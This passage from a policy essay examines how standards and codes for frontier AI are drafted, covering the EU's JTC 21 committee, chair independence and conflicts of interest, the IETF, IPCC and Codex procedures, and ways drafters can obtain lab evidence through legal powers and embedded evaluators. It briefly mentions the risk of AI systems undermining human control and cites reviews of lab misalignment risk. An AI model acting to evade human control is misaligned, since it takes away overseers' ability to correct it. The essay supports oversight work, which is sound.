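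The EU changed the law at the end of that year. According to EUbusiness, when the Commission requests standards, only national bodies from the EU and the European Economic Area may now accept or refuse the request, approve the new projects needed to fulfil it, and adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standards. EUbusiness quotes Margrethe Vestager, then a vice-president of the Commission, as arguing that standards "must be in line with our democratic values".

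National bodies already voted on the final adoption of formal European standards at ETSI, so the reform mattered most at the start of the process, where companies had been able to influence which requests ETSI accepted and which projects it began. The reform took away companies' votes on certain decisions, but their engineers still write the drafts.

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, rather than ETSI, to write the standards for the AI Act, reportedly because it thought US and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand at ETSI (Corporate Europe Observatory, *Bias baked in*).

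The rules may soon change again, because in October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation that would repeal the existing one. Adach (2026) welcomes the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, written on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), the proposal aims to cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four and would let other standards organisations contribute. Some industry consortia give companies direct votes, so if one of them took on part of this work, lawmakers would have to decide whether the 2022 safeguard applies to it.

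### Who sits on the European AI committee

CEN and CENELEC's joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes harmonised standards for high-risk AI systems, such as tools used in hiring. It is the closest European example of countries voting on AI requirements, though it does not write the rules for frontier models.

Experts in the working groups write the drafts by consensus. Delegations from the national bodies make the strategic decisions and vote on the drafts. Commission officials attend without a vote, and so do four EU-funded organisations representing small firms, consumers, environmental groups and workers.

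Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources to try to find out who the experts work for. It found 143 people connected with JTC 21. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55 percent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks and 13 from civil society. Microsoft and IBM had four current employees each.

In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (8 January 2025), the European Commission initially acknowledged that industry still made up the majority of participants and called this a functional feature of highly technical standards. It said more than 200 experts were registered and that there were no official figures on where they came from.

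In February 2026 the European Commission gave the European Ombudsman a different answer, based on a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group had sent out in March 2025. The results showed that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

The two counts cover different people. Corporate Europe Observatory missed everyone who doesn't mention the committee online, perhaps a third or more of the total. The Commission's questionnaire missed everyone who didn't answer it, and the Commission gave no response rate. Companies may also have sent more or fewer people by March, although two months is a short time for a majority to shift.

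How consultants are classified probably matters most. Corporate Europe Observatory counted them with industry, arguing that companies hire them and they don't have to declare their clients. The questionnaire had a category for independents, which a self-employed consultant might well choose, but nobody outside the committee can say how many did. Moving all 24 consultants out of the industry column in Corporate Europe Observatory's own figures would turn industry's 55 percent majority into a 38 percent minority.

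No official list of the experts' employers exists to settle the matter. The committee's membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the committee's confidentiality rules keep even that from the public. The European Ombudsman closed an inquiry into the process without finding maladministration, but made suggestions for more openness (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

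Corporate Europe Observatory suggested applying the rules for the Commission's expert groups. The Commission objected that those rules require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every company that provides AI systems. This is a fair reason not to ban participants with conflicts of interest, but a weak reason not to publish those conflicts.

### One company in several national committees

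Even an agreed headcount would not show how much influence each company has, because votes in JTC 21 belong to countries, and a multinational can join the national body of each country where it has an office. Industry makes up 56 percent of the national committee in France, 50 percent in the UK and 58 percent in the Netherlands, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025). Microsoft employees regularly headed the German, British and Irish delegations. An anonymous expert described people from seven countries raising their hands to make very similar points, and said "they all have the same line manager".

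Microsoft did not control three votes, because heads of delegation must present the position agreed at home. "Industry" in a national committee also includes medical device makers and small software firms that have little in common with Microsoft. Corporate Europe Observatory's best evidence is a national committee member's statement that about 20 people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. If that is typical, how much a company gains from a seat depends mainly on whether it can pay someone to do the work.

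Smaller organisations have trouble taking part. At a March 2026 hearing summarised by the EESC (2026), an EU advisory body, Guido De Jongh of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) said that membership fees keep non-commercial groups out. The European Commission's *NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024) found that 8 of 14 member states had no contact person to help small firms, societal groups or academics take part nationally. The EU does fund its four recognised stakeholder organisations, with average yearly grants from EUR 366,000 for ETUC to EUR 1.65 million for the small firms' group. These grants cover all their work on standards, from toys to machinery, and do not give them votes.

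When the AI standards fell behind schedule, CEN and CENELEC shortened the procedure. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes two decisions from October 2025. The first lets a draft become a standard without the usual final formal vote if the vote at the public enquiry stage is positive. The second has small drafting groups of "already active experts" finish six of the most delayed drafts before the working groups see them for final comments. Some experts in the committee objected, and the chair drew up a plan to meet their concerns. The delay was a problem because companies needed the standards to comply with the Act. But the remedy gives more of the work to people who can already afford to be active and removes a vote that the others could have used.

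### What a vote can't check

Some of these weaknesses are fairly easy to fix. A drafting body can settle the list of voters before it circulates a draft. It can require participants to declare their employer and any client paying them to attend. It can treat a company, its subsidiaries and its paid consultants as one participant across all the national committees, so that seven delegates with the same line manager get one vote. And it can set a minimum number of votes in favour, so that abstentions don't shrink the total until a small minority can block the text.

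These safeguards would still work if five labs held nearly all the knowledge of AI, because officials don't need to understand AI to enforce them, only to find out who pays whom. The rule for combining related participants would be the hardest to enforce, since consultants have many clients and companies can agree on a position without paying each other.

However, voters can only choose among the options that drafters give them. JTC 21 ran into this problem with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. According to an expert quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory, large technology companies pushed hard to use it as the quality management standard for the AI Act. A Microsoft employee had edited the international text and was also editing the European one.

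The international standard used "risk" to mean risk to the organisation. The expert warned that this definition could have let a company balance harm to people's rights against its own opportunity and profit. The AI Act is concerned with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The expert said that nobody on the international committee had challenged the definition, and that the standard had already passed ISO's vote. The Commission judged the standard unsuitable for the Act's requirements, and the dispute delayed the work on quality management by more than a year. A JTC 21 working group led by the small firms' organisation wrote a separate text instead and agreed on it unanimously in October 2025.

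The participants and officials who caught the mismatch could do so because they had both the standard and the law and could compare the definitions. They needed no information from Microsoft.

Delegates can't check a lab's claims about its frontier model because they can't see the lab's records. Suppose 30 countries vote on how often labs must repeat a biological weapons test that the labs say takes ten weeks. The drafters have accepted that figure and dropped the option of repeating the test after every major update, so the countries can only choose between once a year and once every two years. If the test really takes three weeks, both options are weaker than they needed to be, even if every delegate is independent and votes honestly. Adding more voters wouldn't help, because they couldn't see the records either. Somebody has to check the ten-week figure before the drafters settle the options.

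## Appointing independent chairs and authors

Whether anyone checks a lab's ten-week figure depends largely on the chair, who can put the question on the agenda, set how long the group discusses it, and decide whether the lab's answer settles it. *IETF Working Group Guidelines and Procedures* (Salz, 2026), a draft update of the IETF's rules, sets out these powers. A prospective chair negotiates the working group's charter, which defines its scope, with an Area Director, one of the engineers on the IETF's steering group. Once the group exists, the chair publishes the agenda, makes sure that someone writes the minutes, and steers the discussion towards rough consensus. A charter that left out how often to test would keep the group from debating the ten-week figure.

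In the IETF, an editor normally writes the text and the chair judges whether the group accepts it. The chairs of the EU's code did both jobs, so anyone who objected to the wording had to persuade the person who wrote it. According to the European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest*, the chairs were to set agendas, moderate discussions, synthesise the submissions and draft the code.

### Who makes the appointment

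At ISO, the national body that runs a technical committee's secretariat nominates the chair, and a management board above the committee approves the choice. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, a chair must act in a purely international capacity and cannot also be a delegate for a national body in the same committee. This rule doesn't address employers, so a chair employed by a company can comply fully as long as they don't represent a country.

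The IETF uses an annual nominating committee to fill about half the seats on its steering group, as Kucherawy, Hinden and Livingood describe in *IAB, IESG, IETF Trust, and IETF LLC Selection, Confirmation, and Recall Process* (RFC 8713). The president of the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the IETF, appoints the committee's chair, who has no vote on candidates. The chair draws ten voting members at random from a pool of volunteers. The method must use data that nobody can know before the day of the draw, so that no one can rig it and anyone can check it afterwards. If the draw produces a third person from the same employer, the chair skips to the next name.

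The community has at least a week to challenge the draw. The committee then proposes one candidate for each seat, and a separate body, the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), can reject that candidate. Area Directors in turn appoint working group chairs. A company that wanted a friendly chair would have to influence people several steps away from the appointment.

*Nominating Committee Eligibility* (Duke, 2023) calculates how hard it would be to pack the IETF's nominating committee, assuming 300 ordinary volunteers. Without the cap on seats per employer, a company would need to add 365 volunteers of its own to have a 50 percent chance of taking at least six of the ten seats. The cap limits each company to two seats, so at least three companies would have to conspire to take six. Three companies would need 771 volunteers between them, 257 each, for the same chance. Other participants would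 probably notice hundreds of strangers signing up. Duke worked for Google at the time, which the IETF evidently accepted.

The numbers look much worse for frontier AI, because Duke assumes that the 300 ordinary volunteers come from 300 different organisations. If five labs employ most of the people qualified to volunteer, a cap of two seats per lab still allows three labs to hold six of the ten seats, and five labs to hold all ten, without colluding. A drafting body could fix this by capping the regulated companies as a group, perhaps at two seats in ten.

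At the IPCC, governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and the elected scientists who lead each working group choose among them. For its next assessment, the IPCC (2025) appointed 664 authors and review editors from 3,771 nominees. It could turn down more than four in five and still fill every chapter, which is more choice than anyone drafting AI rules has.

Two international bodies that assess AI use variations on these methods. After its 2023 summit on AI safety, the UK government commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report and chose Bengio to chair it. About 30 countries, along with the EU, the UN and the OECD, nominate members of an advisory panel, while the chair and the writers decide what the report says. For the UN's scientific panel on AI, a General Assembly resolution of August 2025 has the Secretary-General propose 40 members after an open call, and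 the Assembly appoints them for three years in a personal capacity. Under a cap like the IETF's, no more than two members can share a nationality or an affiliation, so five labs could hold at most ten seats. Both bodies summarise evidence and make no rules, so labs have less reason to want a seat.

The AI Office alone selected and appointed the chairs for the EU's code. It also ran the process and would later judge the result, and it is part of the Commission, which wanted the labs to sign. A chair with no ties to OpenAI or Google could still owe the job to officials who wanted a text those companies could accept. Giving a second body the power to reject candidates, as the IETF does, would have helped a little. The AI Board, which represents member states, could have done this, although Google was lobbying governments too.

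### One commercial and one non-commercial chair

The AI Act's Advisory Forum, which represents outside interests and advises the Commission and the AI Board, has two co-chairs. *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* (European Commission, 2026) reports that members elected them on 16 November for two years. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT's European office represents the non-commercial members. Catarina Santos Nunes, an executive at Starkdata, a small Portuguese predictive analytics company, represents the commercial ones.

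This arrangement is honest because nobody has to pretend that either co-chair is neutral. Neither should be able to bury a subject without the other noticing. It also distinguishes commercial companies from frontier labs. Starkdata buys and builds on technology in a market the labs dominate, so its interests may differ from theirs.

The Forum's two-chair arrangement would be riskier in a body that writes rules. If both chairs had to agree on every change and one of them spoke for the labs, a disagreement would delay the text or leave it unchanged, which could suit the labs. A drafting body that copied the Forum would need a third person to break ties, and the fight over appointments would shift to who that person should be. The Forum avoids this problem because it only gives advice.

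### Which ties disqualify a chair

The IPCC has the most detailed conflict-of-interest policy of the five procedures. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC after errors were found in one of its reports, and recommended a rigorous policy on conflicts of interest. The IPCC (2011) approved the policy at a session in Kampala, where it also revised its procedures in response to the review.

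The current IPCC conflict of interest policy (IPCC, 2024) defines a conflict as a current interest that could significantly impair someone's objectivity or create an unfair advantage for any person or organisation. Authors must disclose potential conflicts, meaning circumstances that would lead a reasonable person to suspect either of these. The disclosure form covers jobs, consulting, research grants, shares, patents, expert testimony, unpaid board seats and who is paying for the author's travel. Authors cannot start work until the leaders of their working group have evaluated the form, and authors must report changes every year.

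The IPCC distinguishes conflict of interest from bias, by which it means a strongly held view. Someone with a strong view but nothing to gain from it has no conflict, and the IPCC deals with such views by putting people who disagree on the same team. This distinction would be useful in AI, where almost every qualified academic has said something in public about how dangerous the technology is. A lab could object that a chair who has warned about loss of control is biased. That may be a reason to appoint a more sceptical co-chair, but it is not a conflict of interest, because the chair earns no money from the warning.

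Without the distinction, companies can discredit their critics by accusing them of conflicts of interest. *Climate critics try to discredit IPCC author* (Clark, Schonhardt and Harvey, 2025) describes a campaign by allies of the fossil fuel industry against Friederike Otto, a scientist who studies how much climate change contributes to extreme weather. These allies objected to her role in the next IPCC assessment because her work supports lawsuits against oil companies.

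The policy does not keep oil companies out. The IPCC (2021) says industry experts bring a valuable perspective to its author teams. In August 2025 it appointed Mustafa Babiker, an economist who had worked for the oil company Saudi Aramco for almost two decades, as a coordinating lead author. *Saudi Aramco employee named lead author of global climate report* (Mathiesen, 2025) reported that the Saudi government had nominated him. His chapter covers government policies. The Energy Mix's *‘Blatant Political Capture’ Feared as Saudi Aramco Economist Nominated* quotes a campaigner who called the nomination among the most blatant examples of political capture she had seen. A Saudi spokesperson replied in *Saudis, US drive strife inside global climate science body* (Mathiesen, 2025) that the country works constructively to ensure the reports reflect rigorous science.

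The IPCC had checked every appointed author for conflicts, and in February 2026 the committee that oversees the policy found none in the working groups' annual reports (IPCC, 2026). The IPCC apparently did not regard a career at Aramco as a conflict that should keep an author out. The policy allows that reading because it ties a conflict to "a direct and material gain" from what the report concludes, and a salaried economist may not get one. Outsiders can't see the reasoning because the forms and decision records are confidential. If the committee had found a conflict and let Babiker stay because his contribution was unique, it would have had to publish the conflict and its reasons, so the public learns less when the IPCC clears an author.

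Babiker's co-authors and hundreds of outside reviewers can check his work against published research, which limits the damage he could do even if his critics are right about him. A lab employee who drafted the testing rules in an AI code would be relying on evidence that the other drafters had never seen. A drafting body for AI should therefore be stricter than the IPCC and bar anyone who currently works for a regulated company, or owns shares in one, from serving as chair.

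### The EU's criteria and its contractors

The EU's written rules were stricter. Candidates for chair had to have no financial or other interest that could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity, and had to declare any direct or indirect interests related to the code. The AI Office weighed their independence alongside their expertise and their ability to run a large discussion. But it said only that it "might" publish the declarations of those it appointed, and it did not list which ties would disqualify someone. Reviewers could therefore disagree about whether a university research grant from Google counted.

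The chairs also worked unpaid through nine months of weekly commitments and "intensive working periods", which volunteers can do only if somebody else pays their salary. Unpaid chairs depend more on whoever does the supporting work, and the AI Office planned to hire contractors for tasks such as consolidating inputs. The opening consultation alone drew more than 400 submissions, so the people who summarized them could affect which objections the chairs read.

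The contract went to the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained to the European Ombudsman about the two consultancies. As Kroet reported, Wavestone announced in 2023 that it would work with Microsoft to deploy the Copilot assistant in French companies, and it won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, the year drafting began. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which earns substantial revenue from generative AI services. The Commission's tender had barred bidders with conflicting interests that might harm their work on the contract.

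The conflict was easy to foresee, although nobody has shown that either firm altered a summary, and firms that know enough about AI to do this job will often have AI clients. Keating's *EU watchdog slams Commission for appointing BlackRock as ESG finance advisor* reported the Ombudsman's ruling that the Commission had not properly considered conflicts when it hired BlackRock to study sustainable banking rules. The Ombudsman also called for better procurement guidelines. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), the campaigners said that the Commission had never answered the criticism they made in April, before they filed their complaint in June. The Ombudsman does not appear to have published a decision on the complaint. Even a finding against the Commission would not have bound it, because the Ombudsman can make recommendations but can't enforce them, as the environmental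 law group ClientEarth points out.

A drafting body could avoid most of this by having its own staff summarise the submissions and leaving only the video calls and mailing lists to contractors. If it must use a consultancy, it can publish a list of the firm's AI clients and post each summary next to the original submission, so that anyone who feels misrepresented can say so.

### The industrial AI envoy

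The Commission had a similar dispute in 2026 over a more senior post. *Von der Leyen's AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism* (Haeck, 2026) reported that Jim Hagemann Snabe, chair of Siemens' supervisory board, would advise the Commission on industrial uses of AI. Four campaign groups wrote to the Commission in June to object. *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026) lists the ties that worried them. Besides his Siemens role, Snabe sits on the boards of Bloom Energy, which provides on-site power for data centres, and the investment fund Temasek. One of the campaigners also alleged that he owns millions of euros' worth of shares in AI companies.

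The Commission did not reply, and on 10 September the Ombudsman opened an inquiry. MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026) describes the inquiry as a request to correct the failure to answer the letter. The European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026), a case page from November, concerns the alleged conflict of interest itself, under the EU's staff rules and its rules on special advisers. Snabe meanwhile continued his work and outlined his plans to the AI Board on 18 November, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

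The Snabe case shows why conflicts of interest should be checked before an appointee starts work, even though Snabe does not write rules for frontier labs and Siemens isn't one. The complaints reached the Ombudsman after he had started, when withdrawing the appointment would have embarrassed everyone involved. The IPCC avoids this by requiring the form and the evaluation before any work begins, which adds a few weeks. For a handful of chairs, a drafting body could also publish the proposed names and declarations for two weeks before confirming the appointments.

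### Who can overrule a chair

Even a well-chosen chair makes mistakes, and the IETF lets participants appeal. The IESG (2025), the IETF's steering group, restated that participants can appeal any action by a working group chair, an Area Director or the steering group itself, normally within two months. They must identify the decision, their grounds and the remedy they want.

IETF appeals start with the chair and go on to the Area Director, the steering group and the Internet Architecture Board. Scott Bradner, who edited the IETF's rules for its standards process, explained in the IETF mailing-list thread *Model proposal* (2020) that the Internet Society's board, which hears final appeals, considers only claims that the written procedures are themselves wrong or unfair.

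The IETF publishes the appeals that reach the steering group, but not necessarily the discussion of them. In October 2025 the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein, who had disputed two chairs' claim of consensus, complained that Area Directors could discuss appeals in secret. The IAB (2025) found no violation, citing long-standing practice, and suggested that Bernstein propose a different policy if he disagreed. One member recused himself. Private deliberation may be justified, but the reasons for the decision need to be public. Otherwise participants have to trust the people deciding the appeal just as they had to trust the chairs.

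Appeals also take up a lot of volunteers' time. A draft on the IETF's website proposes that appeals should need support from three active participants, who need only agree that the matter deserves review. A company with dozens of engineers at the IETF would easily find that support, but an academic working alone might not.

The AI Office's call for the EU's code contains no procedure for appealing a chair's decision or removing a chair. Participants who thought a chair had ignored an objection could complain to the AI Office, which had appointed the chair, or wait for the AI Office and the AI Board to assess the whole text at the end.

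An appeals panel limited to procedure would be useful even when a few labs hold the expertise. Its members could check, without access to a lab's records, whether the chair replied to the academics who proposed a faster test or gave a reason for dropping the rule on repeat tests. They could send an unanswered question back with an order to answer it, but could not rule on whether the test really takes ten weeks.

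### Finding people who understand frontier models

Strict independence rules can exclude most people who have trained a frontier model, because they work for a lab or used to, and many academics, because they rely on the labs for grants or computing power. If a drafting body bars them all, it may end up with chairs who can't tell a real technical obstacle from an excuse, and those chairs may defer to the labs more than a former insider would. Duke similarly warns that overly restrictive criteria make it harder to get a broad pool of talent.

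The AI Office found thirteen people for the code, but the pool of candidates is small enough that Bengio led both the International AI Safety Report and one of the code's working groups. When the same few people are repeatedly appointed, their opinions shape several texts, however independent they are.

Former lab employees are probably the most underrated source of chairs. The IPCC disregards interests that have expired and can't reasonably affect current behaviour. By that standard, a safety researcher who left a lab two years ago and no longer holds its shares could serve, and would know which claims about testing to doubt. A confidentiality agreement with the lab might prevent the researcher from explaining those doubts, so the declaration of interests should cover such agreements too.

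Disclosure is the easiest remedy for people with current ties, but also the weakest. Julia Steinberger, a lead author of an earlier IPCC report, told Truthout that filling out forms does not stop someone from having their employer's interests at heart. Disclosure gives readers a reason to be suspicious, but a reader who can't check the ten-week figure gains little from learning that its author works for a lab.

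Mixed teams work at the IPCC because several authors can read the same studies and notice if a colleague misrepresents one. A team of three drafters with one lab employee lacks this check on questions that only the lab employee can answer, because the other two will either defer or guess.

Recusal, where a person with a conflict leaves the room for the relevant discussion, works well when the conflict is narrow, such as a patent on one measuring device. But a rule on testing frontier models affects everything a lab does, so an engineer with shares in OpenAI would have to leave the discussions for which the drafting body wanted an engineer.

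The remaining option is paid leave, under which a lab engineer would join the drafters for a year. If the lab keeps paying the engineer's salary, it is in effect paying for a drafter. If the drafting body pays instead, that problem goes away, but the engineer may still own shares in the lab and expect to return to the old job. Selling the shares would remove the first conflict, but few engineers would give up a valuable holding to help write a code of practice.

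None of these remedies makes a current lab employee a suitable chair. They are more useful for people who advise the chair. Lab staff can explain how a test works, comment on drafts and point out errors, as long as somebody else decides which of their claims to accept. Drafting will be slower with an outside chair, who will need explanations that an insider would not.

### The next job

A chair may have no ties to any lab when appointed but hope to work for one afterwards. Labs pay far more than universities and are among the most obvious employers for young AI safety researchers. A chair who hopes to join a lab might avoid making enemies there, perhaps without noticing, and no declaration of interests would show this.

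Existing rules barely cover where people go to work after they are appointed. The IPCC considers possible future interests too speculative to count, although a pending job application does count. At the IETF, as Kucherawy and colleagues explain, a nominating committee member who changes employer partway through can stay, even if the new employer then has three members on the committee. The AI Office's call does not limit what the code's chairs could do afterwards.

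Commission officials must report any new job they take within two years of leaving, and senior ones generally cannot lobby their former colleagues for the first 12 months. The European Ombudsman examined the case of a manager who left in July 2024, after more than 25 years at the Commission, for a senior regulatory post at a multinational company, and found that the Commission had handled the risks properly. MLex's *EU Commission handled antitrust official's move to law firm properly, Ombudsman rules* (2025) mentions measures to keep the official away from earlier cases. The EU therefore has workable rules for competition officials who leave for industry, but the outsiders who wrote its code for frontier AI could have joined a lab within a week of finishing it.

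A drafting body could require its chairs and lead authors to report any job talks with a regulated company and to stop drafting until the talks end. It could also bar them from joining such a company for a year after the text is final. Officials could enforce both rules without AI expertise.

A year is a long time in this field, and it is hard to ask unpaid chairs to wait that long before working for a lab. Paying them would make the wait fairer, and a contract would let the drafting body enforce it. Paying thirteen people would cost little compared with what the labs spend on lobbying. The wait should also apply to support contractors, since a consultancy that summarises submissions in March could be selling its services to one of the labs by September.

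## Obtaining technical knowledge without depending on the labs

A chair's independence doesn't help much if only the lab can say whether testing a model for biological weapons risks takes ten weeks. But labs control some facts more tightly than others, so a drafting body should work out which facts it needs and who else could supply them.

### What drafters need to know

Once a lab sells access to a model, outsiders with enough money and skill can often find out for themselves what it can do. The nonprofit METR does this regularly. However, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A bigger limitation is that outsiders see models late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a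 lab may use a model internally long before releasing it, and that many risks depend on the lab's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

Most of the evidence on what a safeguard costs is in the lab's own records, such as computing bills, staff hours and delayed releases. Outsiders can estimate some of these costs, because computing power has a public price and evaluators know what they spend. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's recent assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. A drafter could cite that figure, about 27 person-weeks, if a lab called outside assessment impossibly expensive. Sales lost to a late release are much harder for an outsider to estimate.

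Nobody knows for certain what will be feasible by a given date. A lab's engineers can make a better guess than anyone else, but they have a motive to name a later date. Drafters can ask whether a rival already does what the lab calls impossible, or compare the lab's earlier forecasts with what happened.

The ten-week claim combines a fact from the lab's records, how long the last test took, with a prediction that the next test can't go faster. Drafters should ask about the two separately.

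### How Codex separates science from policy

Codex gives factual questions and policy choices to different people. The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), which first met in 1956, evaluates additives, contaminants and residues of veterinary drugs. FAO and WHO also run a panel that evaluates pesticides, and neither panel is formally part of Codex. The scientists work out how much of a substance a person can eat every day for life without appreciable risk, and government delegations then set the limit in the standard.

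FAO and WHO choose the scientists from people who answer open calls, based on expertise and regional balance. Members serve in a personal capacity and declare their interests beforehand. Governments can ask for a substance to be evaluated, but they don't pick the panel or edit its findings.

The panel's secretariat then publishes a call for data. Manufacturers send much of the material, often as unpublished study reports. An assigned expert reads the full reports and summarises them before the meeting, where the whole panel debates the result. The scientists typically take the highest dose that did no harm in the most relevant animal study and divide it by 100. The first factor of ten allows for people being more sensitive than animals, and the second for some people being more sensitive than others. A harmless dose of 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight in rats becomes a limit of 0.1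 milligrams per kilogram in people. If studies are missing, the panel can set a temporary limit and withdraw it if the manufacturer doesn't supply them by a deadline.

Company data can be thin. For ractopamine, the feed additive that split Codex in 2012, JECFA relied on a study of six men. It took the dose that had no effect on them, 67 micrograms per kilogram, divided it by 50 and rounded down to 1 microgram. The European Food Safety Authority reviewed the same evidence in 2009 and concluded that the study could not support a limit. The EU therefore had some scientific basis for its opposition in the vote, which its scientists could explain because they could see how small the study was.

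The pesticide panel had a similar problem with the weedkiller glyphosate. In 2015 the WHO's cancer research agency, which uses only publicly available evidence, classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic. A year later the pesticide panel, which also considered unpublished company studies, found it unlikely to cause cancer through food. The two bodies were answering slightly different questions, since the agency asks whether a substance can cause cancer at all and the panel asks about the amounts people eat. Still, readers who couldn't see the company studies had trouble telling how much those studies had contributed to the disagreement.

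Regulators have ways to check the studies that manufacturers submit. In the 1970s American inspectors discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, which tested chemicals for many manufacturers, had fabricated results. Governments responded with rules that require laboratories to keep their raw data and open it to inspection. Since 2021 the EU has also required companies to notify its food authority of the studies they commission for an application before the studies start, so that companies can't hide unfavorable results.

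AI has little of this machinery. Toxicologists follow standard protocols, and any competent laboratory can buy the chemical and repeat the test. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI has no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might undermine human control, and that companies don't usually make claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly confirm or refute. An AI version of JECFA would therefore have few standard studies to review.

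Separating factual questions from policy decisions would still help. The chairs of the EU's code judged both whether a measure was practicable and whether to require it. A drafting body could ask a separate panel how long a test takes and publish the answer before the drafters decide how often labs must repeat it. If the panel finds that the test takes three weeks, the drafters can't justify requiring it only every two years by saying it takes too long.

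### Why the IPCC's method leaves a gap in AI

IPCC authors rarely need to ask a company for anything because they can draw on a very large body of published research. The first volume of the latest assessment cites more than 14,000 papers. IPCC procedures also allow unpublished sources, but authors must check their quality and make them available to reviewers.

The IPCC's best-known error was a claim in its 2007 report that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. The report cited a publication by the campaign group WWF that had not gone through scientific peer review. Outside glaciologists noticed the error and traced the claim back to a magazine article. The IPCC's authors and reviewers had missed the mistake, but readers could still catch it because the report cited its source.

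An IPCC-style review of frontier AI would mostly cover what the labs had chosen to publish. In August 2026 Anthropic stated publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same document, which METR was allowed to read. The central estimate in the private version was just under two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the real figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. A careful review of the published evidence that month would have repeated Anthropic's public statement, which was defensible but left out how close the figure was to two.

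### Officials who can check for themselves

Governments can hire people who understand the technology. The European Commission has decided to use its own staff rather than outside consultants to assess the AI Act's harmonised standards. In February 2025, about a dozen officials from its digital department and its in-house science service reviewed every draft. Their checklist covered, for example, whether tests are reproducible and whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices. They found several problems, including requirements at the wrong level of detail.

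As with ISO/IEC 42001, the officials needed only the drafts and the law. But to check whether a lab's test takes three weeks, an official has to run the test or see the records of someone who has.

National AI security institutes, of which the UK's is the best known, can run tests. But an institute that relies on labs' cooperation can lose access to their models, and its skill doesn't help without that access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

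Public expertise can also depend on the labs in less obvious ways. CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* describes a study by Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón, who argue that large technology companies are becoming "co-stewards" of the EU's rules because they supply much of the expertise and infrastructure. The study is an interpretation of policy documents and does not measure influence, but it suggests that an institute should have its own computing power, or at least get it from a company whose models it doesn't test.

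### Legal powers to demand evidence

The EU can obtain technical information without a lab's cooperation. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund et al., 2024) lists the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. The Office can demand information from a provider, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for safety measures. In serious cases the Commission can take a model off the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds for a fine include giving incorrect or misleading information in response to a request, but not exaggerating in a workshop.

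These powers would still work if the five labs refused to talk, which makes them the strongest option available. But they did not help the people who wrote the first code, because under the Act's original timetable they applied from August 2026, more than a year after the code was final. They also exist mainly to check compliance and investigate risks, so the AI Office could not easily demand testing records just to settle a drafting dispute. Confidentiality rules would also limit what it could pass on.

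Officials revising the code will have evidence that the first chairs lacked, because signatories to the safety chapter send the AI Office a report on the risks of each model the chapter covers.

The Act's scientific panel could connect these powers to the drafters. The Commission planned for up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI providers. The panel can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model and ask the Commission to request information from a provider when the panel needs it for its own work. That work includes developing methods for evaluating models, which is close to what drafters of testing rules need.

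Paskov and colleagues propose a task force of vetted independent researchers to keep evaluation standards up to date, either within this panel or the Advisory Forum. The panel seems the better choice because companies sit on the Forum. The panel could then do for AI roughly what JECFA does for food, and the Commission could use its legal powers to back the panel's requests for data.

### Evaluators inside the labs

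Labs can also let outsiders examine their models voluntarily. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, for a pilot on the risks of AI agents inside AI companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* notes that, with stated exceptions, no redacted material was important to its conclusions. Because four competitors answered the same questions, a drafter can compare their answers and notice an odd one, unless the labs agreed on what to say.

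Anthropic went further in October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it will let evaluators see the information and publish reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees got desks, equipment and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions within predefined categories, and it decides what falls into them.

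On paper, the new terms are much better for METR. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that, under the old terms, Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, though, and they worked from only one internal document.

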